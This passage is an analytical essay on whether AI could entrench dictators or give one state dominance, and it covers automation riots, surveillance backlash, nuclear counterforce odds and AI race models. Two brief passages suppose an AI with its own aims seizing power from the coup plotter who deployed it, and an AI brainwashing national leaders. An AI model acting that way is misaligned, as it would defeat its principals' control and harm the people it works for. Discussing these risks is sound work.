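An automated government would still need people to maintain it until machines could do that too. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts. The most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, which use Dutch equipment, so most rulers would depend on foreigners as well as their own engineers. A few thousand people with rare skills could do as much damage by striking as Iran's oil workers did.

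Forethought argues that robots could eventually do physical work more cheaply than people. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. But it accepts that robots need significant progress before they can match people at every task. Until then the engineers have some power, though a ruler can watch and reward a few thousand engineers more easily than a whole population.

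Machines that run the same software may also fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Forethought warns that military systems designed in a hurry by a single AI project could also share weaknesses, and that somebody who found one might disable or capture many weapons at once.

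In Granovetter's terms, an army of identical machines has a single threshold. Human soldiers defect one by one, and each defection encourages others. Identical machines might ignore a crowd of a million and then all stop when someone finds the right flaw. This would make the government safer from ordinary protesters but more vulnerable to a skilled insider or a foreign enemy.

The machines might not stay loyal, either. Forethought considers the possibility that a plotter unknowingly uses AI with aims of its own. His coup could succeed at first, but the AI could then seize power from him. This danger might deter a plotter, but only if he noticed it and was cautious enough to hold back.

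*Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) goes further, arguing that even the strictest authoritarian state cannot control autonomous AI. Veitch thinks such systems are becoming a source of power that the law cannot hold responsible, since they are not legal persons and punishment does not deter them. This is a good reason to doubt that courts can restrain AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that a dictator can, since he can switch off a machine without prosecuting it. Veitch argues more convincingly that governments may come to rely on AI so heavily that switching it off would be ruinous.

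Even with obedient AI, building the army would be difficult. Davidson expects it to run on hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, rather than one model directly controlling every drone and vehicle, while military engineers look for signs of tampering. He said that keeping such a force under the secret control of a few people might be impossible. This objection applies less to a head of state who can give orders openly.

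Nothing like this army exists in 2026. Forethought says the AI it describes is far beyond today's. Both sides in Ukraine use enormous numbers of drones but still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Controlling a population also takes a lot of people, even with a surveillance system like Xinjiang's. A government that tried to replace its police with today's robots would be easier to overthrow.

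Even before it can replace soldiers, AI could make rulers safer by giving human forces better information. A commander who knows which units are wavering can send them elsewhere before they face protesters. But he still needs people to carry out his orders, and they may refuse.

### Could such a ruler stay in power for ever?

The economist Bryan Caplan considered permanent dictatorship in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He observed that the harshest regimes of the 20th century did not last, and that popular revolt was not the main reason. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died because their successors were less committed to their regimes' original aims. Subjects and officials could also see that people in freer countries lived better.

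Caplan worried that technology could remove these limits. A ruler who lived much longer would put off the problem of succession, and better tests of loyalty would help him choose reliable subordinates. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours for its people to envy. He guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Like Davidson's 10%, this estimate is a judgement.

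AI gives a regime another way to survive its ruler's death. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI could preserve a set of goals for an extremely long time. Human followers forget, disagree and raise children who want something else, but computers can store exact copies of an AI in many places and compare them to correct errors. A dictator could leave instructions that machines would still be trying to follow long after he died. Forethought makes a similar argument about the leaders of a coup.

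Preventing revolution would not be enough to make a dictator impossible to overthrow. Suppose he has a 5% chance of losing power illegally each year, and uprisings account for 11% of that risk, as they did in Svolik's figures. If AI prevented every uprising but changed nothing else, the annual risk would fall to about 4.5%, and he could expect to last about 22 years instead of 20. He would gain far more from preventing coups. This calculation understates the importance of popular unrest, which often gives coup plotters their opportunity.

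Lasting a thousand years is much harder. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a 37% chance of surviving a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a millennium. To have an even chance of lasting a millennium, it must keep the annual risk below about 0.07%. It would have to prevent nearly every coup, rebellion, defeat and technical failure, including kinds nobody had thought of.

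But the risk might not stay constant. A regime that survived its first few decades might find and remove its remaining weaknesses, making the next century safer for the regime than the last. This is why Caplan cared so much about foreign rivals. A ruler with perfectly loyal machines could silence everyone at home and still lose a war to another country.

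## Could the programme provoke the revolt it is meant to prevent?

An AI programme could anger people by taking their jobs, watching them, or making them afraid of the machines. Each of these has driven some people to violence, but none has yet brought down a government. Riots, protest votes and local bans have been much more common than revolution.

### Lost livelihoods

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began to attack threshing machines, which separated grain from its husks and replaced men who did this by hand. Threshing had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. The riots spread to 45 counties, and by 1832 there had been more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. People named the riots after "Captain Swing", an imaginary leader whose name the rioters signed on threatening letters.

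Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so the economists searched 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, and added machines recorded in agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 26.1% in those with a recorded machine and 13.6% in the rest.

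That comparison could mislead, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. To address this, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were worth using only for wheat, which was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with a lot of clay therefore had fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to how angry the labourers were. These parishes also had fewer riots after 1830, but not before, when machines were rarer. They were similar to other parishes in population density and spending on poor relief.

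Using differences in soil, the economists estimated that each recorded machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots. This is probably too high for a single machine, because most machines never appeared in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had a machine advertised in the newspapers. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, one machine caused roughly 0.7 extra riots, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

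Labourers with other ways to earn a living rioted less. The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby. It was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons are less reliable because they do not use differences in soil to test whether the machines caused the riots.

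The army put down the riots and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the rioters did not lose completely. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the areas with riots adopted new technology more slowly for decades. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that the riots also helped bring about Parliament's extension of the vote in 1832. Frightened rulers made a concession, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts.

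Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare matters more as technology destroys more jobs, because welfare lets society become richer without ruining the people who lose their work. In a study of Europe between 1919 and 2008, he and Jacopo Ponticelli similarly found more unrest when governments cut spending.

In modern democracies, the main political effect of automation has been on how people vote. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in 2021 that western Europeans whose jobs were more vulnerable to robots were more likely to support the radical right. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if American workers' exposure to robots had not grown in the years before. But he won each of those states by less than one percentage point,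 so many other things could also have changed the result.

AI has not yet destroyed jobs on anything like the scale that threshing machines did. In 2025 economists at Stanford found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs had no similar fall in employment, and researchers at Yale found no general disruption of the labour market that year. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that technology companies were still laying off thousands of people in July 2026. Such layoffs are a poor measure of automation, because companies also cut staff when they have hired too many or need money for other things.

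The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll in which 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs.

Caprettini and Voth point out that more recent technologies have usually displaced workers gradually and have often created skilled jobs. A government that pushes AI into the whole economy as fast as possible may not get such a gentle transition. Its unemployed might also be harder to ignore than the threshers, who lived in villages far from Parliament. Many young office workers live in capital cities, where a crowd can threaten a government directly.

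### When people attack the cameras

On 24 August 2019 protesters in Hong Kong sawed through a "smart lamppost" and pulled it down with ropes. The government said the lampposts collected data on traffic, weather and air quality and did not recognise faces, but the protesters did not believe it. A company that supplied parts for the lampposts withdrew from the project after people published personal details about its staff.

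Hong Kong's protests had begun months earlier over a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, not over the lampposts. They faded during the pandemic and under the national security law that Beijing imposed in 2020. The police have since planned to install tens of thousands more cameras.

In democracies, people can use political pressure to stop camera surveillance instead of destroying the cameras. San Diego installed more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras, promoting them as a way to save energy and count traffic. Residents objected when they learned that the police were using the footage, and in 2020 the mayor cut off access to it. In 2025 Austin let its contract for Flock's number plate cameras lapse after residents worried that immigration officers would use the data. Such victories may not last. In 2023 San Diego's council approved 500 new camera streetlights with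 number plate readers.

In Hong Kong and San Diego, people were angry partly because they thought officials had misled them. A government that said from the start that its cameras were for control would avoid that complaint, but it would have to admit what people had suspected.

Resentment of surveillance does not seem to be enough to start a revolt. The Uyghurs of Xinjiang have not risen up against the surveillance system there, and East Germans stormed the Stasi's headquarters only after the regime had lost control. This fits Kuran's account of people who hide their anger until it is safe to show it.

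Surveillance can also turn a local dispute into a political one. American opponents of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise. According to *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026), police scan social media for posts against these projects. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that police have arrested residents at public meetings. Being watched or arrested could give people with local complaints a grievance against the state as well.

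The police have real threats to investigate, as the attacks of 2026 show. But Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, argues that they should limit their search to signs of violent intent and that politicians should answer everyone else's concerns. This seems sensible, because a broad watch list would include many people who had only opposed a building.

### Fear of the machines in 2026

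Fear of AI is now common in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of random samples. In one, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. In another, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

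The size of the majority depends on the question. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, but people split 50 to 49 on whether it was good or bad for them personally. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, about half as many as saw a high risk to jobs.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held this view in September. When asked which party would handle AI better, the largest group, 39%, trusted neither. In a survey described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), corrupt government officials were the most common fear, as they are every year, and AI harming politics was the third. A government that openly built AI to control its people would combine these two fears.

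Few of these people join street protests. Financial Express reported that about 400 people marched past AI companies' offices in San Francisco in July, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gave a lower figure. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds marched in London in November. In Granovetter's model, small crowds can grow quickly, so their size should not be given too much weight, but these had not done so by the end of the year.

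The opposition has been much stronger at the ballot box. On 3 November, voters in ten American states voted on 41 local measures on data centres and supported new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Citizens had proposed more than half of the measures, and a campaign group estimated that technology companies and their allies had outspent them by about 100 to 1 (Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026)).

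These votes were less sweeping than press reports made them sound. National Law Review notes that many measures covered only projects above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or lasted for a limited time, such as 180 days. Some places imposed broader restrictions. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Voters were thinking more about their bills and water than about superintelligence.

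State legislatures have also begun to act on fears of an AI catastrophe. In 2025, California passed a law that requires the biggest AI developers to publish their plans for avoiding one. President Trump has tried to restrict such state laws, so the conflict is now partly between the states and the federal government.

A few people have used violence. At about 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Four days later, according to prosecutors, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. He was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives and investors.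 He has pleaded not guilty.

McCabe (2026) examined these attacks in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. According to Exame's summary, *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), both attacks met the study's definition of terrorism, but nobody died, and the researchers found no link between the attackers and no organisation behind them. Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026) reports that the protest group Stop AI condemned the attack on Altman's home.

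Threats are much more common than attacks. World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳* cites a CNN review of more than 100 police reports, which described dozens of threats connected with data centres. Very few of the threats led to violence. In April, thousands of workers evacuated a building site in Utah because of a note about a bomb in a portable toilet.

The two armed camps that de Garis described do not exist, although the attacks of April 2026 look like an early stage of the conflict he predicted, which included assassinations and burning factories. The frightened majority mostly votes, and the people who want superintelligence work through companies and lobbyists. Many Americans also belong partly to both camps, because they think AI is bad for society but useful to them.

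### Redundant and disaffected citizens

People in a dictatorship, unlike Americans, usually cannot vote against a data centre. Veitch argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states lack the legitimacy of elected governments, so they depend on economic growth to justify their rule. AI could bring growth, but by reducing the need for human labour. The better it works, the more "redundant and disaffected citizens" the government has to manage, and punishing scapegoats will not restore the lost jobs.

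Veitch also doubts that machines will replace the loyalty the state loses. Authoritarian governments rely on people who will make sacrifices for the nation or the party. An AI can only imitate this commitment, so the state might replace imperfectly loyal people with machines that have no loyalty. A ruler may not mind this while the machines obey him, but he would have little other support if they stopped obeying.

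The argument is incomplete because discontent alone is not enough to cause a revolt. Leon Trotsky, who helped lead the Russian Revolution, observed that if hardship alone caused uprisings, the masses would always be in revolt. In *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), the sociologist Theda Skocpol compared the revolutions in France, Russia and China. She found that pressure from foreign rivals had weakened each state before it fell, and that peasants were able to act together against their landlords. Jack Goldstone, who studied earlier revolutions and rebellions, found that they tended to happen when a government was short of money, its elite was divided and ordinary people were easy to mobilise, all at the same time.

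Research on civil wars gives some support to this view. James Fearon and David Laitin found that poverty and weak government predicted civil wars between 1945 and 1999 better than ethnic or religious divisions did. Other researchers have found that groups shut out of power are more likely to rebel, so grievances matter too. But grievances usually lead to revolution only when the people who hold them are organised or the government is weak.

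China has already been through mass layoffs without a revolt. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, its state companies laid off roughly 30 million workers, many of whom had expected a job for life. In March 2002 tens of thousands protested in the north-eastern city of Liaoyang. The authorities jailed two of the protest leaders and paid the workers some of the money they were owed. Workers protested in other cities too, but they did not unite across the country, and the protests did not split the party leadership. There was also no revolt after official youth unemployment in Chinese cities reached 21.3% in June 2023 and the government stopped publishing the figure for several months.

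Job losses from AI could be harder for a government to manage than these earlier ones. Many of the workers laid off by China's state companies found other jobs while the economy was growing quickly, and English labourers who lived near manufacturing towns could find work there. If AI took the new jobs as well as the old ones, displaced workers would have no other jobs to move to. But a government with productive machines would have more money for pensions and police, and surveillance would help it find the organisers of a revolt.

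A split in the elite may be the greater danger to the ruler. The first people AI makes redundant could include junior officials, lawyers, engineers and officers, as well as graduates who had expected to join them. They know one another, understand how the state works and have some idea where it is weak. Goldstone found that earlier regimes became unstable when too many ambitious people competed for too few good positions. A ruler could keep paying such people to do nothing, but they would still have lost their influence.

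## Could AI let one state dominate the others?

AI could help a leading state overpower countries without nuclear weapons long before it could do the same to China, Russia or the United States. To dominate a nuclear power, the leading state would have to stop almost every warhead that might hit its own cities, in an attack that nobody can rehearse. That seems unlikely in the next few years but is harder to rule out for the 2030s, especially if AI starts to improve much faster than rivals can respond.

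### How a lead in AI might become a lead in everything

A state has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead lets it impose its will on all others. Nick Bostrom popularised the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition, as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), requires enough superiority for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the state must be able to keep its position indefinitely. The United States has the most powerful armed forces in the world but is nowhere near this standard, since it could not even stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

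The best-known argument that AI could let one state dominate the others is in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series Situational Awareness by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his account, AI starts doing AI research, and each generation helps to build the next one faster. Eventually the leading state has billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, and can put them to work in other fields too. They make the economy grow faster, which pays for larger forces. They also design new weapons and find flaws in other countries' computer networks.

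Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade if nobody slows it down. At that speed, ten times the usual one, a three-year lead would equal 30 years of ordinary progress. At 100 times the usual speed, a lead of less than four months would be enough. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues cite, Aschenbrenner therefore argues that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", even against a country with nuclear weapons.

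This calculation assumes that factories and armies speed up as much as research does. It also depends on a far greater acceleration than anyone has measured. Even if weapons technology had matched the near-doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic, a one-year lead would equal only about two years of ordinary progress.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one state could pull ahead even if AI improved gradually. He acknowledged that the Industrial Revolution was an awkward precedent, because it made several countries enormously powerful, never just one, and they kept one another in check. He later wrote that his argument contained a big mistake.

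### Why nuclear weapons are the main test

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that even a small nuclear force can protect a poor country from a much stronger one. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that the combined economies of South Korea and the United States are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet neither country has persuaded the Kim family to give up its nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see why the Kims would change their minds if AI made both economies ten times larger.

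Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. Kim Jong Un would probably risk more to stay in power than an American president would risk to remove him. For the same reason, Winter-Levy doubts that AI-powered sanctions, propaganda or cyberattacks would force a nuclear state to give way on something it considers vital.

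But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they do not defend everyone else. Fearon accepts that better targeting and cyber operations could help a state seize land from a non-nuclear country, or land that a nuclear power does not think worth a nuclear war. Drones similarly helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A state could therefore gain power over much of the world while falling well short of Bostrom's definition.

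### Finding the weapons and hiding them

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to defeat a second-strike capability. An attacker can destroy the weapons before anyone fires them, shoot down the missiles that survive, or cut off the people who would order their launch.

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint clues that a human analyst would miss: sounds, the effect of a steel hull on the local magnetic field, and surface wakes that satellite radar can detect. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine the sensors found. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also expects laser satellites to detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Existing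 satellites fall well short of that. NASA's ICESat-2, for example, can measure the seabed down to about 40 metres, and only in very clear water.

A navy has cheap ways to protect its submarines. It can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers, jam the enemy's sensors, or keep its submarines near home, where its own forces can guard them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, beyond the reach of any hostile fleet. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. However, at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, and because the Soviet navy was slow to change how it operated them.

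China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under bridges and often move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so developers have plenty of pictures to train AI on. An attacker would not need a launcher's exact position if it could narrow the search to an area small enough to bombard. Lalwani's countermeasures include fake launchers, weapons that destroy satellites (in a crisis), and netting over roads, which a country can put up without good AI.

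AI might improve missile defence by predicting a missile's path and telling real warheads from decoys. But the defences would have less than 30 minutes to hit objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and a decoy usually costs less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a defence that stopped every missile would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon suggests that an attacker could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

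AI is perhaps most likely to give an attacker an unexpected advantage against nuclear command systems, because it is already good at breaking into networks. The American command system contains more than 150 separate systems. States protect theirs by running several networks with different software, keeping important parts disconnected from outside, and burying some bunkers 700 metres underground. A cyberattack that only delayed retaliation could still give the attacker time to find more launchers. But cutting off the leaders may not prevent retaliation, because some states have prepared for it. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet "dead hand" system was also designed to allow retaliation if the leaders were cut off.

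The attacker could practise on a copy of the enemy's network but could not properly test any of this, because a trial on the real one might look like the start of a war. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no previous attempts to learn from. The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine all the sensor data accurately enough. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

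### How good would a first strike have to be?

Suppose a country has 100 warheads, and an attacker destroys each one with probability p. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that none survives is p^100.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

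An attack with a 95% chance of destroying each warhead will almost certainly leave some intact. Larger arsenals are even harder to destroy completely. China had about 600 warheads in early 2025, and an attacker with a 99.9% chance of destroying each one would have only a 55% chance of destroying them all.

Missile defence makes the attacker's task easier. If the strike destroys 95% of the 100 warheads and the defences stop 90% of the rest, each warhead has a 0.5% chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through is then about 61%, which is higher than with a 99% effective strike and no defences.

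Independence means that whether one warhead survives doesn't change the odds for another. But many warheads share a submarine or a command system. Suppose the 100 warheads are on five submarines, with 20 on each, and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each submarine. The chance that no warheads survive rises from 0.6% to 77%, but if the attacker misses even one submarine, at least 20 survive. The average number of survivors is still five, but complete success and disastrous failure are both more likely.

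A flaw in the attacker's own system could spoil the whole operation. If there is a 10% chance that the defender has a decoy that fools the attacker's detection software everywhere, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90%, however good the weapons are. If the attacker otherwise has a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, the decoy risk lowers the chance of complete success from 90% to 81%. A failure that affects all the warheads could also favour the attacker, since malware that silenced the defender's entire command system might stop every warhead at once. Neither side can be sure in advance which of these failures would happen.

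Some strategists think the attack need not be perfect. American policy has long treated limiting the damage from a nuclear war as worthwhile, because losing two cities is not as bad as losing 20. Most academics reply that no sane leader would start a war expecting to lose two. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, summarised their view as that a 95% effective strike would leave the stakes unchanged, though she thought facing five missiles was very different from facing 300. Whether a leader would take the risk probably depends on what they expect to happen without an attack. A leader who believed the country was about to be destroyed anyway might accept being hit by five missiles.

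### Could AI make the attack affordable?

Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that cost has done more than physics to prevent a disarming strike. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to find launchers and submarines, drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which he thinks would make leaders less reluctant to order one. The rival could build more missiles, but each would cost more to build than to counter.

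Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. In the accounts he examined of two satellite launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development made up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70% to 80%, and production includes welding, assembly and materials as well as office work. Part of this saving is plausible because, as Pimpale points out, some components are expensive mainly because of the research and testing behind them.

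A tenfold saving might not be enough either. Pimpale imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. A tenfold saving on the interceptor would only make the two costs equal. To give the attacker a clear advantage, he supposes a hundredfold saving, which brings the interceptor down to $100,000. The attacker also needs many interceptors for each missile, because at any moment most of those in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles fired together could take about 16,000 interceptors.

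Pimpale's argument is stronger if AI also makes the attacker much richer. A state with ten times its rival's income could afford to spend several dollars to counter each dollar the rival spent. The rival might also respond too late, although nets and decoys are quick to make.

### How long would a lead last?

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested one about four years later, in August 1949. Leads in AI have been much shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best openly downloadable models were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These estimates use public models and predate the newest ones. A state that kept its best systems secret could be further ahead than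 outsiders knew.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catching up is easier than leading, partly because states can steal models. A trained model is a set of files, and a copy works as well as the original. Spies also try to steal the technology behind the models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI computers while secretly working for Chinese firms.

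However, a stolen model needs chips to run on. Aschenbrenner's billions of automated scientists would need vast data centres, which are much harder to steal than a model. A lead in computing power could therefore last longer than a lead in software, and American controls on chip exports are partly meant to preserve the country's lead in computing power.

The leader would also need time to turn better AI into usable military forces. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories, training and thousands of small decisions that people will disagree about. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major weapons programmes were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. At that rate, rivals would have years to copy the AI before the weapons were ready.

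Some projects are much faster. SpaceX put about 7,000 Starlink satellites into orbit in less than six years, and Ukrainian drone makers can change a design within weeks. AI that found mobile launchers in data the United States was already collecting might need no new hardware. Winter-Levy thinks rivals might not notice such a breakthrough, but would see a new missile defence system being built and have time to respond. If so, the leader might briefly have an advantage that no one else knew about.

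### What would have to be true?

For one state to dominate all the others, including the nuclear powers, several things would have to be true together:

1. Its AI improves too quickly, or too secretly, for rivals to catch up.
2. It turns that AI into working sensors, weapons or malware before its rivals find countermeasures.
3. The attack works against every nuclear rival. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, counts an advantage as decisive only if the state can disable all other arsenals at once. An American attack that disarmed Russia but not China would fail this test.
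4. Its leaders are willing to attack without a full test, or can convince others that they are.
5. It can control the countries it defeats, and its AI keeps obeying it.

The fourth condition is political as well as technical. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. It had few bombs, and according to Winter-Levy, its leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise attack. Pimpale replies that a state known to be capable of a disarming strike could get its way without carrying one out. For this to work, rivals would have to believe in a capability that the state itself had never fully tested.

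Military victory might not bring obedience either. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose its will in both. An army of obedient machines, which no state has, might make an occupation easier.

A superintelligence might get around all these obstacles in a way nobody has imagined. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He compares arguing about such possibilities to "Calvinball", a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that no policy can protect against an AI that can do anything physics allows. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon has shown that the known methods face serious obstacles, but we cannot infer from his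 reasoning how likely an unknown method is.

### Why the belief matters even if it is false

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than how close AI really is to transforming military power. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that countries' beliefs about AI progress affect the risks they will take in adding AI to their nuclear forces.

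Fearon thinks that worry about American missile defences has already contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Those defences could not have stopped Russia's full arsenal, so the threat was smaller than Russia feared.

The steps a country takes to protect its deterrent can make an accidental war more likely. Winter-Levy gives the example of mobile launchers that drive faster to avoid detection and so have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire. One that fears a disarming strike may launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, even though the sensors could be wrong. Some governments might even consider attacking the leading country's AI programme first.

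Lalwani advises governments to be careful how they talk about racing to build a "wonder weapon". A state that openly promised to dominate the others with AI could provoke them into taking all these risks even if its programme was failing.

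## Does racing for military AI make disaster or war more likely?

A race for military AI probably makes an accident more likely, because it rewards developers who skip precautions. Its effect on the risk of war is less certain. Most recent studies link arms races to wars, but researchers disagree about how much the races contributed to the wars. The nuclear arms race of the Cold War ended without a war between the superpowers. Some writers think racing is still safer than letting a hostile state win.

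### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between teams, which could be companies or countries, that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

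A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is their "enmity". Teams with an enmity of 0 do not mind who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. The leader's capability is higher by Δ, so the rival can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. It has two options:

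- **Stay behind.** The leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival then gets 1 − e. On average it gets s(1 − e).
- **Overtake.** The rival wins with a safety level just under s − Δ, which is also its average payoff.

The rival does better by overtaking if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead is therefore Δ/e, capped at 1. If the leader is more careful than that, the rival will cut its own precautions and overtake.

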